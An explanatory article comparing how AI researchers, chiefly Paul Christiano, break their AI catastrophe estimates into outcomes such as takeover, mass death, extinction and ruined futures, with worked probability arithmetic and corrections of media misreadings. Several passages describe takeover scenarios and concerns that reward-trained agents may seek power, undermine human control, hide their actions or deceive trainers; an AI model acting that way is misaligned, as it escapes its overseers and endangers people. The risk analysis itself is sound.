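# How individual researchers split their AI risk estimates by outcome

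## What an outcome breakdown separates, and why people publish them

People who study the risks of advanced AI often give a percentage chance that it leads to catastrophe, commonly called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Each person gives a single figure, but its meaning varies by speaker. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed several of these estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These figures don't show whether Amodei thinks extinction is more likely or less likely than Hinton does.

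Some researchers have published an outcome breakdown, in which one person gives separate probabilities for different ways the future with AI could turn out. The best known is Paul Christiano's, from April 2023. Christiano led work at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026.

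### The Bankless interview

Christiano's breakdown came out within days of his interview on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. Early in the episode, *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano*, the hosts, Adams and Hoffman (2023), asked how likely he found the scenario of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned for more than twenty years that advanced AI could destroy humanity. They titled the segment, which lasts about two minutes, "Percentage Likelihood of Death by AI".

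Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in 'doom'* (2023) gives the fullest account of Christiano's answer. He said there was "something like a 10-20% chance of AI takeover", with many or most humans dead. He expects a transition of about a year from AI systems that are "a pretty big deal" to accelerating change, and many troubles in that period would feel like AI problems because they came so soon after AI. Overall, he said, this might raise the chance of "doom" shortly after human-level AI to 50/50.

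The 10–20% estimate covers only events in which AI systems take control and a great many people die, while the 50/50 estimate covers anything ruinous within a short period, including a war that humans start and fight with new weapons.

Headlines about Paul Christiano's Bankless interview each gave only one of his two estimates. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* used the top of his 10–20% range and called a takeover with many or most people dead an "apocalypse", though the article quotes both estimates. Business Insider used 50%, as did The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'* and TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*. The Independent left out the 10–20%, while TechRadar's article distinguished the two estimates. In Fortune, Bove's (2023) *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10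 to 20% chance'* included the outcome with the number, as the rest of its long headline mentions both the takeover and the deaths. Bankless had also been imprecise when it announced the episode to subscribers. Hoffman's *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano* gave the 10–20% as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome for the human race" and did not mention the 50/50 estimate.

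Christiano told a reader that he wrote the breakdown largely to avoid confusion, after he quoted a few numbers on a podcast and saw some people misinterpret them. He did not name the podcast, but the dates point to Bankless. Business Insider and Fortune ran their stories on 3 May, after the breakdown came out, so he must have had earlier misreadings in mind.

Before Paul Christiano published his breakdown, people already associated him with a low number. In March 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander opened *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, with the risk of human extinction. He then listed various people's figures, from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to over 90% for Yudkowsky, with Christiano at 10–20%. In an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano had said about 10%, but only for doom from "AI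 alignment per se", which leaves out every other way to ruin the future. One reader of the breakdown, whose own figure for an irreversibly ruined future was 80–90%, admitted to having thought that Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%, when it was actually 46%.

### Takeover, mass death, extinction, existential catastrophe

AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems govern the world and neither share human values nor care much about helping people. It can happen without anyone dying. Christiano described it again at a public lecture in Toronto in November 2026, which Wells (2026) reported at length in *Driverless*. He said the AI systems would "call the shots", as humans do today, and a president who wanted to stop them would have no more success than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He discussed deaths separately, and thought it "reasonably likely" that many people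 would die during the transition, or shortly after it if the environment stopped being habitable.

Wells's subtitle nonetheless reads "AI will probably kill most of us", which is a much stronger claim. It may be based on another line from the lecture, which Gibbs (2026) used as the headline of *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. But the most likely cause of death can still have a probability below 50%. If someone had a 30% chance of being killed by AI and no more than a 25% chance of dying from any other single cause, AI would be the most likely cause of their death, but they would still probably die of something else.

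Christiano uses "most humans die" to mean that more than half of all living people die. Extinction means that no humans remain. In a world of eight billion, a disaster that killed five billion would count as most humans dying but not as extinction. Existential catastrophe is the broadest of these terms. It covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, including losses that leave many people alive.

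Such a future does not require mass death. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described people delegating more and more work to AI systems until they have in effect taken on 100 billion new employees. Everyone might still be alive by then, but this collective system would be far more powerful than humans and could stop anyone who tried to undo the change. Almost none of the "people" (Christiano's quotation marks) doing anything in the world would want it undone.

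It also doesn't require extinction. Suppose AI systems take over and build so much industry that most of the planet can no longer support human life. A few hundred million people survive in the rest, but their descendants never regain any say in what happens on Earth.

A future can also be ruined without an AI takeover. A commenter on *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a post that redraws the breakdown as charts, imagined a dictatorship in which one immortal human holds all political power and AI keeps the regime stable. Such a regime could arise without anyone else dying. It would be an existential catastrophe if it lasted forever, but the commenter argued that it might not, and that humanity could get another chance after a thousand years under "Cyber-Caligula". That future is hard to classify because it is clearly not good but not irreversibly bad.

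Most humans could also die without an existential catastrophe, as would happen if a war killed five billion people and the survivors rebuilt. Christiano allows that an AI takeover may not be an objectively terrible future, although he thinks it is pretty bad in expectation.

Each of these probabilities also has to be given for a specific period. Most of the 2023 breakdown covers the ten years after somebody builds powerful AI, which Christiano defines as AI capable enough to make human labor obsolete. His later figures run from the date he gave them. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over one year and 15% over three. He treated deaths separately, as something that could follow. Two months later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk of takeover over the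 next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

### When to add and when to multiply

Breakdowns are easy to misread even when every term is clear, because some of the figures overlap and others do not. An invented forecaster makes this easier to see. The forecaster pictures 100 equally likely futures and sorts them like this:

| What happens | Futures | Most humans die in | Extinction in |
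|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 30 | 12 | 3 |
| No takeover; war or disease kills most people | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| No takeover; permanent human dictatorship, most people live | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Good future | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Something else | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 5 |

The rows are exclusive outcomes, meaning that no two of them can happen together, so their probabilities add. The chance of a takeover or a permanent dictatorship is 30% + 10% = 40%. "Something else" is a residual category: probability for outcomes that fit none of the named ones. (To keep the sums short, this forecaster expects no mass deaths there. A real one could hardly be so sure.)

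Takeover and the death of most humans happen together in 12 of 100 futures, so adding the 30% for takeover to the 20% for most humans dying counts those 12 twice. The chance of at least one of the two is 30% + 20% − 12% = 38%. The 20% already includes extinction, so extinction adds nothing to the 38%. Estimates for different time periods can overlap too. Christiano's 15% for three years already includes his 4% for one year, so adding them to get 19% would count the 4% twice.

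A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. Most humans die in 12 of the 30 takeover futures, so the probability that most humans die given takeover is 12/30, or 40%. Multiplying the 30% probability of takeover by this 40% gives the 12% probability of a takeover in which most humans die. Multiplying 30% by the overall 20% probability that most humans die would give 6%, half the right answer, because mass death is much more common in this forecaster's takeover futures than in the rest. Reversing the condition also changes the result, since the probability that there was a takeover given that most humans die is 12/20, or 60%.

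The same table gives an expected share killed, which is the average fraction of people who die, weighted by the probability of each outcome. If everyone dies in the 5 extinction futures, 80% of people die in the other 15 futures where most die, and AI kills nobody in the remaining 80, the expected share killed is 5% + (15% × 0.8) = 17%. That is a little below the 20% chance that most humans die and more than three times the 5% chance of extinction.

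If asked for a p(doom), this forecaster could honestly answer 5%, 20% or 30%. The forecaster could also honestly answer 48%, the combined chance of a takeover, a disaster that kills most people or a permanent dictatorship, though that total assumes humanity never recovers in the six futures where some people survive a war or a plague.

Reporters can drop the conditions on an estimate as easily as they drop the outcome. In Toronto Christiano said that if AI development continues as rapidly as possible, a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". He hoped the real risk was lower, because he hoped governments would slow development. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, opened with a coin toss over "the next year or so", which shortens the period by about two years, and included the condition about speed only in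 a quotation further down. Calculating an overall figure would require Christiano's probability that development does go ahead at full speed and his estimate of the risk if it does not. Wells reports neither, only that even with a slowdown "the risk remains exceptionally high". Constantin (2026) has a better headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, which gives the outcome, the period and the figure in a dozen words.

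### Splitting by outcome and splitting by premise

An outcome breakdown sorts futures by what has happened in the end. Another common way to take a risk estimate apart is to list what must be true for disaster to happen at all, and to give each premise a probability, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did in a well-known chain of premises. The invented forecaster might have reached 30% for takeover that way:

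- 80% that somebody builds powerful AI this century;
- 75% that, if so, some of it is misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims go against what its developers intended;
- 50% that, if both of those hold, the misaligned systems end up governing the world.

The second and third figures are conditional probabilities, so all three can be multiplied to give 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.3.

A chain like this estimates the probability of a takeover, but not how many people would then die. It also leaves out the 18 futures in the table where war, disease or a dictator does the damage. Adding a premise to the chain multiplies the result by a number no greater than one, so the result falls or stays the same unless the forecaster raises the other factors to compensate. By contrast, adding another kind of disaster to a list of outcomes adds some probability, which tends to raise the total.

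Which split is more useful depends on the disagreement. A split by premise can show that two people who both put takeover at 30% hold opposite views about how hard alignment is. A split by outcome is more useful when people accept the same premises but disagree about whether anyone survives. The 2023 talk *Will AI end everything?* is mostly a guide to what goes into a probability estimate, so it can leave the outcome as human extinction "or the like". Christiano's breakdown does nearly the reverse. It gives no probability that anyone will build powerful AI, and most of its probabilities cover the period after someone has built it.

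## Paul Christiano's breakdown, figure by figure

Christiano opened his April 2023 breakdown with two distinctions that people often missed when they asked about his views. The first is between dying and having a bad future. He saw a good chance of bad futures without extinction, such as an AI takeover that leaves people alive. The second is between dying now and dying later. Even if AI doesn't kill people itself, AI and other technologies might speed up change so much that something else kills them soon afterwards. Christiano would not call those deaths "from AI", though he doubted most people would find the difference comforting.

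The labels "now" and "later" are slightly misleading, because his figures for both kinds of death cover the same ten years. The difference is whether AI systems kill people or something else does, such as a war, which might well come first.

### The estimates

Christiano gave three headline probabilities in 2023 and split each into parts:

| Outcome | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15%: humans build the AI systems that take over<br>7%: the AI that humans build does not take over, but it builds smarter AI, and a takeover follows |
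| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11%: because of an AI takeover<br>9%: for other reasons, such as war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22%: AI takeover<br>9%: most humans die for other reasons<br>15%: some other way, such as a permanent dystopia |

The 15% for takeover by human-built AI includes any takeover that happens before human cognitive labor is basically obsolete. Christiano may have had in mind a scenario he described on Bankless, quoted in Fortune (2023), in which people have already deployed AI everywhere and have no defense if all those systems turn on them. He thought this was the most likely way for people to die. The 7% covers a slower scenario in which people build AI systems that behave well and hand over their research to them. Those systems then design successors that nobody can check,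 and the successors take over.

The breakdown gives 15% for two separate outcomes. One is takeover by human-built AI, which is part of the 22%. The other is "some other way", which excludes takeovers.

### Five exclusive outcomes

The three headline figures overlap: their sum, 88%, would count a takeover that kills most people three times. Sorting the same futures into five exclusive outcomes removes the overlap:

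| Outcome | Probability | Part of the 22% (takeover)? | Part of the 20% (most humans die)? | Part of the 46% (ruined future)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, and most humans die | 11% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Takeover, but most humans survive | about 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| No takeover, but most humans die | 9% | No | Yes | Yes |
| No takeover, most humans survive, future ruined some other way | 15% | No | No | Yes |
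| None of these | 54% | No | No | No |

The second and last of these probabilities are calculated from Christiano's figures (22% − 11% = 11% and 100% − 46% = 54%); he did not state them himself. The 54% covers all remaining futures, some of which could still be bad.

The table also shows how his podcast answers fit the breakdown. The 10–20% he gave on Bankless corresponds to the 11% in the top row, plus the chance of a takeover that kills many people but fewer than half. The 50/50 estimate corresponds to the 46%. A listener could not have learned from those two numbers that he thought a takeover most people survive was about as likely as one that kills most people.

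The 46% includes the sum of 22% and 9%, which treats takeover and mass death from other causes as mutually exclusive. If a war killed most people in year three and AI systems took over from the survivors in year six, the sum would count that future twice. The overlap is probably too small to matter.

The sum also counts every disaster that kills most people as permanent ruin. If the survivors recovered in a third of the 9%, the total would drop to 43%. The biggest assumption is that every takeover counts as ruin, even though Christiano allowed that some might not be terrible. He was counting the loss of humanity's control over its own future. Someone who cared only about how well people lived might accept half of the takeovers that most people survive, which would lower the total to about 40%.

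### Most humans and all humans

Christiano gave no probability for extinction in the 2023 breakdown. His probability of extinction within the ten-year period can't be higher than the 20% he gave for most humans dying, but the figures don't show how much lower it is.

One reader asked whether "dying" meant every human, all mammals or all animals, and whether it would count if AI left alive a group so small that humanity ended when its members died of old age. Christiano replied that he meant more than half of humans dying. He thought that if humans died, many other animals very likely would too, but he had no strong view about insects.

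His own wording had added to the confusion. When he summed the 46%, he called the 9% an "additional extinction probability", although he had given that figure for most humans dying without a takeover. He told the reader that this was imprecise. He had assumed that, outside takeovers, the chance of most humans dying was very similar to the chance of extinction. He still thought this was roughly true but wasn't sure of his exact view.

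It is safer to read the 9% as "most humans die" than as extinction. In another comment, Christiano described the world as reasonably robust against extinction, in contrast to takeover and other failures, and a 9% chance of extinction within ten years from things like war and terrorism seems high for such a world. If the 9% did mean extinction, the total probability of extinction would be between 9% and 20%, depending on how many of the deadly takeovers killed everyone.

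A later reader used Christiano's figures to estimate the chance of extinction. Dividing 20% by 46% gives 43%, so extinction could make up at most 43% of Christiano's ruined futures. The reader then guessed that fewer than 70% of the disasters that kill most people would kill everyone, which reduces the share to under 30% and puts extinction below about 14% overall. Christiano never gave a figure for how many of those disasters would kill everyone.

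Christiano also said that his 20% was fairly close to his expected share killed, meaning the average fraction of people who die across all futures. If the disasters in which most people die kill 90% of people on average, they would contribute 20% × 0.9 = 18% to the expected share. For the total to reach 20%, an average of 2.5% of people would have to die in the other 80% of futures, or 200 million people in a world of eight billion.

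If those disasters kill only 60% of people on average, they contribute 12 percentage points to the expected share of people killed, and the other futures would need an average death toll of 10%, or 800 million people. This seems much less natural, so Christiano probably expected that a disaster that killed most people would kill nearly all of them. But "fairly close" is loose, and if it covers an expected share of 15%, the disasters could kill 75% on average with no deaths in any other future.

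### Deaths after the first ten years

The ten-year limit applies to the 20% and the 46%, but Christiano put no time limit on the 22% for takeover. He described the 7% as covering a takeover "some day further down the line". When a reader asked whether that still meant within ten years, he said that almost all of his takeover probability fell within ten years of powerful AI. He had not separated earlier takeovers from later ones in the breakdown, and his views were not precise enough to do so.

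The 46% makes sense only with this answer. A takeover 30 years after powerful AI would count toward the 22% but could not count toward a total that covers only ten years. Takeovers could also come before powerful AI exists, since the 15% includes those that happen while human labor is still useful. The total presumably includes these early takeovers.

Christiano puts the probability of takeover at 22%, and of a takeover that kills most people at 11%. A reader who had charted the figures pointed out that dividing the second by the first doesn't strictly give the chance that most people die given takeover. The 11% covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, while the 22% covers takeovers at any time. On this reading, the result of 11/22, or 50%, is a minimum. If there were a further 3% chance that a takeover kills most people after the ten years, the conditional probability would be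 (11% + 3%) / 22%, or 64%.

Christiano's answer about timing makes the problem smaller. If nearly all takeovers happen within ten years, the 11% omits few deaths from later takeovers. But AI systems could take over in year eight and slowly make the planet uninhabitable, so that most people die in year fifteen. Those deaths would be missing from the 11% even though the takeover would be included in the 22%. The best summary of Christiano's 2023 view is that a takeover had at least an even chance of killing most people, and that any survivors would be spared mainly because the AI systems cared about them a little.

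### The readers' diagrams

Several readers turned the breakdown into charts. One made a spreadsheet to show how the figures overlap. Another version was a Sankey diagram, a flow chart in which each band's width shows its probability. The bands for different kinds of takeover split, and the deaths were combined again at the end. A more geometric version came with a warning that it was less faithful to the numbers. A separate post on the Effective Altruism Forum had two more charts. One reader there liked how easily a flow chart showed the distribution of future worlds, but warned that some of its flows might be wrong.

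The warning was justified, because Christiano split takeovers in two different ways and never said how the splits fit together. He divided the 22% by who builds the AI, into 15% and 7%. He also gave 11% for takeovers that kill most people within ten years. A flow chart has to show how much of that 11% comes from each kind of takeover, but the breakdown leaves this open:

- If AI built by AI always killed most people, it would account for 7 of the 11 points. Human-built AI would account for the other 4, and its takeovers would kill most people in 4/15 of cases, or 27%.
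- If AI built by AI never killed most people, human-built AI would account for all 11 points. Its takeovers would kill most people in 11/15 of cases, or 73%.

Christiano's figures are equally consistent with anything between these extremes, so a chart with a single band from takeover by human-built AI to mass death adds an estimate he never made.

### What the figures assume about prevention

When a reader asked whether his probabilities assumed that people would try to prevent disaster, Christiano said they were "all-things-considered" estimates that accounted for people doing their best to reduce the risk. His 15% for takeover by human-built AI is therefore an estimate of the risk remaining after those efforts.

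In reply to a reader who thought disaster was at least 95% likely unless society changed radically, Christiano first said there was perhaps a 50% chance of AI takeover with no policy effort to avoid it, compared with 22% given realistic efforts. He then corrected himself, saying the 50% was closer to his estimate for takeover by human-built AI alone if nobody made any effort to avoid it. The right comparison was therefore with 15%, his estimate for that kind of takeover given realistic efforts. By these numbers, he expected prevention to remove 35 of the 50 percentage points, or 70% of the risk from human-built AI.

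If people went on indefinitely making no effort to avoid an AI takeover, he thought one was quite likely eventually, perhaps 80–90% if nothing else went wrong first. But he also thought "no effort" was hard to define. Some of what companies did to make their products work would also make a takeover less likely, and it is unclear whether that counts as an effort to avoid one. In the no-effort scenario he described, developers sell AI to police forces and armies, which use it to enforce existing laws and win wars. Governments pass few new laws against AI, and the developers do not become paramilitaries.

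The other reader's 95% was the chance of disaster if people tried to prevent it and their efforts, however great, turned out to be inadequate. The gap between 50% and 95% is therefore hard to interpret, since the two figures assume different conditions. Christiano still thought it reflected a real disagreement. He had very little idea how serious a problem takeover would be, and he had little sympathy for people who were confident either way. He said it might be reasonable for someone who was sure that the problem was real and hard to fix to double his takeover probabilities. Doubling the 22% gives 44%, which is almost as high as his figure for all kinds of ruin together.

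Another reader asked how much more pessimistic Christiano would be if every alignment researcher quit the next day and nobody replaced them. He replied that his predictions had little to do with any alignment research then under way. He was uncertain about how hard the problem was, including whether AI systems would learn to deceive the people training them, and whether models trained to answer easy questions honestly would also be honest about hard ones. He also wondered how much intellectual work AI systems could do for people before becoming able to take over. This implies that the 35 points he credited to prevention depended mostly on things people had yet to do.

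### How precise the figures are

Christiano warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously. They were best guesses meant to communicate what he believed, and they did not come from a calibrated model. Only the 15% for takeover by human-built AI was really related to his day job, and he did not recommend deferring even to that. On the other questions, he was "just a person who's thought about it a bit in passing". The 46% combines the 15% with three estimates on those other questions: 7%, 9% and another 15%.

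He also said that he gave different numbers on different days, usually without any new evidence. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, which are odds of 1:1, 2:1 and 1:2. If the odds for the 46% figure also doubled or halved, it could be anywhere from 30% to 63%, and the 22% for takeover could range from 12% to 36%. Christiano did not say that every figure varied this much, but even a much smaller variation would exceed the difference between 22% for takeover and 20% for most humans dying.

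One reader suggested that if Christiano's answers varied from day to day around some underlying belief, he could publish their average or a range covering most of them. A range would at least have shown readers which differences they could ignore.

Christiano told readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". The phrase has no standard meaning, but roughly, one significant figure lets a forecaster choose between 10%, 20%, 30% and so on, while zero allows only an order of magnitude, such as 1% or 10%. Half a significant figure might allow something like 10%, 20% and 50%. Rounded that way, the probabilities of takeover and of most humans dying are both 20%, the probability of a ruined future is 50%, and the 11% and 9% for the two kinds of mass death both become 10%.

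The exact sums in the breakdown are useful for showing which outcomes each total includes, but they do not make the estimates accurate to the nearest percentage point. Christiano said that his numbers added little beyond expressing a basic stance. He thought that an AI takeover was a real possibility, not an exotic one, and that the world would probably be changing so fast by the time powerful AI arrived that a great deal would happen in the ten years after that.

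### The September 2026 statement

Christiano published new probabilities on 9 September 2026, when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had been a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was joining the boards of both OpenAI and the foundation, but Christiano mentioned only the foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. An agreement with California's attorney general, quoted by a reader below Christiano's statement on the forum LessWrong, gives the committee authority to halt a model's release. The foundation described Christiano as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate.

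In the statement, he said there was now a "meaningful risk" that a rapid acceleration in AI would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

Christiano gave two main reasons. First, AI systems might soon be able to do all of the research needed to improve AI. OpenAI had predicted that this could happen within 18 months, while his own forecast ranged from several months to several years. Second, each improvement would produce more and better automated researchers, who could make further improvements. He thought that within six months of full automation, the field might make more progress in algorithms than it had in almost a decade, and he believed this would result in superintelligence.

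His other reason was that developers train AI agents to maximize reward, which might lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they had done. He thought recent incidents showed that this danger was more than theoretical. If people built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and "most people could die".

The 4% for one year and the 15% for three years are in a footnote. Like the 2023 figures, they are all-things-considered estimates, and Christiano again said they did not come from a precise or stable model. Together they imply that he expected the annual risk to rise. The 11 percentage points between them fall in the second and third years. Given a 96% chance of no loss of control in the first year, that is about 6% a year, compared with 4% in the first.

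In the statement, Christiano gave no probability that most people would die, that humanity would go extinct, or that the future would be ruined without a loss of control. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) nonetheless quoted him as one of the pioneers in its headline, though he had written about loss of control and the possible death of most people. The article omitted the 4% and 15% figures and the condition that people would first have to lose control of superintelligence.

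Christiano's estimates from April 2023 and September 2026 are both 15%, but the first covered all takeovers by human-built AI, however long it took to build, while the second covers only three years. If both describe the same kind of event, and he thought any risk remained after 2029, his total estimate must have risen above 15%.

However, the two figures may not describe quite the same event. In the 2026 scenario, AI systems do the research that leads to superintelligence, so humans may not have built the systems that take over. Some of the 15% for the next three years might belong with the 7% in the 2023 breakdown, so the fairer comparison is with the full 22% for takeover. On that comparison, he could have kept the same total and expected most of the danger to come soon. One LessWrong reader thought becoming a director might have softened Christiano's language, but still found the statement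 stark compared with his earlier writing.

### The November figures

Christiano's two estimates from November 2026 are easier to compare with the others when the conditions are next to the numbers:

| Date | Outcome | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Takeover by human-built AI | Expected efforts at prevention | 15% |
| April 2023 | Takeover by human-built AI | No effort at prevention | about 50% |
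| September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control within one year | All things considered | 4% |
| September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control within three years | All things considered | 15% |
| November 2026, lecture | Takeover within three years | Fastest possible development | "something like a coin flip" |
| November 2026, interview | Takeover within one year | None stated | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |

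The coin flip from the Toronto lecture is close to the 50% Christiano gave in 2023, and both figures assume a world that takes few precautions. The lecture figure is much more alarming because it covers only three years. Its condition also seems easier to meet, since it assumes only that people build AI as fast as they can, in the easiest way. The 2023 figure assumed that people made no effort at all to avoid a takeover, and Christiano doubted that this was even coherent.

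Christiano's estimate probably rose in the two months between the 4% figure and the interview, because he had new evidence. Constantin reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month, as well as a finding by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The interview figure looks like 10%, but his wording, "more like 10% than 1%", is vague and also fits 4%, which is four times 1% while 10% is only two and a half times 4%. He may therefore have given much the same estimate twice.

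In the same interview, Patel asked about the risk of takeover, and Christiano added that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. His 10% estimate of takeover risk allows for the possibility that developers slow down, while the one third applies only if they don't, so dividing the first by the second does not give a valid 30% chance that superintelligence would take over. Christiano said the risk of takeover would be significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions.

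Another figure from November came from Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, though Wilkins attributed it to Christiano. Shlegeris said there was a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year people would be unable to live normally because they were "dead or enslaved", or because of collateral damage. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*, had correctly attributed the quote to Shlegeris four days earlier. Shlegeris's 20% covers wars and the release of biological weapons as well as takeover, so adding it to Christiano's estimates would mix different outcomes as well as two people's views.

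## Three other ways to build a breakdown: Ngo, Alexander and Soares

Christiano gave each outcome a number and added the numbers up. Others built their breakdowns differently. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was then at OpenAI, imagined a race between solving alignment and taking over the world. Scott Alexander asked about the goals of the first AI systems that humans could no longer stop. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, sorted futures by how much value they would contain. A percentage from one of these breakdowns often has no counterpart in the others.

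### Ngo's race between two tasks

Ngo posted his estimates in 2023 as a comment on Christiano's. He deliberately kept them basic and said he didn't usually try to produce very accurate probabilities for such questions.

He began by asking which would happen first, people solving alignment or AI systems taking over the world. He was pretty uncertain, but he thought solving alignment was easier. If one of the two happened, he gave a 60% chance that alignment would come first and a 40% chance that takeover would, though he noted that this might depend heavily on how people deployed their AI. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misuse at 10%. He saw no particularly strong argument for any one kind of misuse catastrophe, but he thought AI would be very good at generating weapons. He set aside 33% for futures that would not fit any of his categories very well.

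His published totals were 24% for takeover, 31% for doom, 36% for "fine" and 33% for "???". They add up to 124% because the 31% already includes the 24%. Ngo didn't show his working, but these multiplications reproduce his figures:

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fits none of the categories | given directly | 33% |
| Catastrophe from misuse | 0.67 × 0.1 | 7% |
| AI takeover | 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.4 | 24% |
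| Fine | 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.6 | 36% |

Takeover and misuse together make up the 31% for doom. Ngo must have deducted misuse before takeover, because the reverse order would have given 0.67 × 0.4 = 27% for takeover instead of 24%, leaving 4% for misuse. Doom would still be 31% and "fine" would still be 36%. Because he deducted misuse first, a future in which terrorists ruin the world shortly before AI systems would have taken it over counts as misuse.

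The step from solving alignment to "fine" is the weakest, because a company in a hurry might not use the solution. If one in ten of the "fine" futures ended in a takeover anyway, Ngo's takeover probability would rise from 24% to about 28%.

Ngo put the probability of everyone dying at 15–20%, compared with about 30% for doom, because in about half of the takeovers he pictured, many humans would end up living pretty reasonable lives. Half of the 24% for takeover is 12%, and adding the whole 7% for misuse gives 19%. The total would be 15% if only 3 of the 7 points for misuse were disasters that kill everyone.

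This calculation leaves out futures in which AI systems take over but leave a few thousand people alive, or leave billions alive in misery. Humanity would survive, but not many people would be living reasonable lives. If a quarter of the worse takeovers were like this, the 19% would fall by 3 percentage points and still be within Ngo's range.

### The futures that fit no category

Ngo described his 33% as Knightian uncertainty. The term comes from the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished between chances that can be calculated, or measured from past frequencies, and cases where people have no valid basis for classifying what might happen and can only estimate. By that standard, all of Ngo's figures are estimates, including the 60% and the 40%. The 33% differs from them because he had no particular story in mind for it.

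The 60/40 split applies only if people solve alignment or AI systems take over, and the residual category covers futures in which neither happens. For example, people might spend centuries with AI that mostly does as they ask and that nobody fully understands. Or humans might merge with AI so gradually that nobody could say whether a takeover had occurred.

Christiano's 15% for ruining the future "some other way" is also a catch-all, but by definition it covers only bad outcomes, whereas Ngo's 33% could include good futures or terrible ones. Ngo's figures therefore allow a chance of doom from 31% (if all of the unknown futures turn out well) to 64% (if none do), and a chance of a good future from 36% to 69%.

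One way to get a single number from Ngo's breakdown is to assume that the unknown futures go wrong as often as the known ones. That gives 46% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4), which happens to equal Christiano's total for a ruined future. Ngo himself gave 31% as his p(doom), which amounts to assuming that none of the unknown futures are catastrophes.

If Ngo lost confidence in his categories and raised the residual from 33% to 50%, while keeping the other outcomes in the same proportions, his p(doom) would fall from 31% to 23%. If he became more confident and lowered the residual to 20%, it would rise to 37%. A reader who saw only the headline number would think he had become more optimistic in the first case and more pessimistic in the second, when only his confidence in the categories had changed.

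A residual category is still better than none, because without one a forecaster has to put every strange future in a category that doesn't fit or leave it in the remainder, which readers will probably assume is good. But the forecaster should also guess how much of the residual category is bad, which Ngo did not do.

### Alexander's point of no return

Alexander's (2026) breakdown, in *My AI Opinions*, also centers on a race between solving alignment and losing control. He published the post on 11 June, after someone misinterpreted his beliefs, so that he could refer people to a single list. The list has dozens of probabilities, on subjects from job losses to negotiations with China, and three of them are enough to build an outcome breakdown.

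Alexander defines the point of no return as the point at which humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. The AI might be able to kill everyone immediately, or AI might control so much of the government and the economy that people could no longer coordinate to change course, even if the killing were still years away. Alexander adds in a footnote that the AI also has to survive, so it needs a plan for producing power and running data centers once humans are gone.

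He expects this some time after AGI, which he defines as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs. He gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives the gap between AGI and the point of no return a 25% chance of lasting less than 3 years, a 50% chance of less than 10 and a 75% chance of less than 50. Alexander calls the figures for the gap a "hand-wavey" attempt to combine some of his other estimates. In the scenario he finds most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and the point of no return comes in the late 2030s or early 2040s.

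*My AI Opinions* then gives three probabilities for what happens when AI gets there:

- If corporations pursued safety only as much as normal corporate incentives encourage, there would be a 50% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return would want to eliminate the human population.
- Given how much corporations actually pursue safety, the chance is 20%.
- If those first AIs don't eliminate humanity, there is an additional 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential. The AIs might do it for reasons of their own, because they are partially misaligned. They might be aligned to a regime with abhorrent values. Or a war or an engineered disease might strike on the way to superintelligence.

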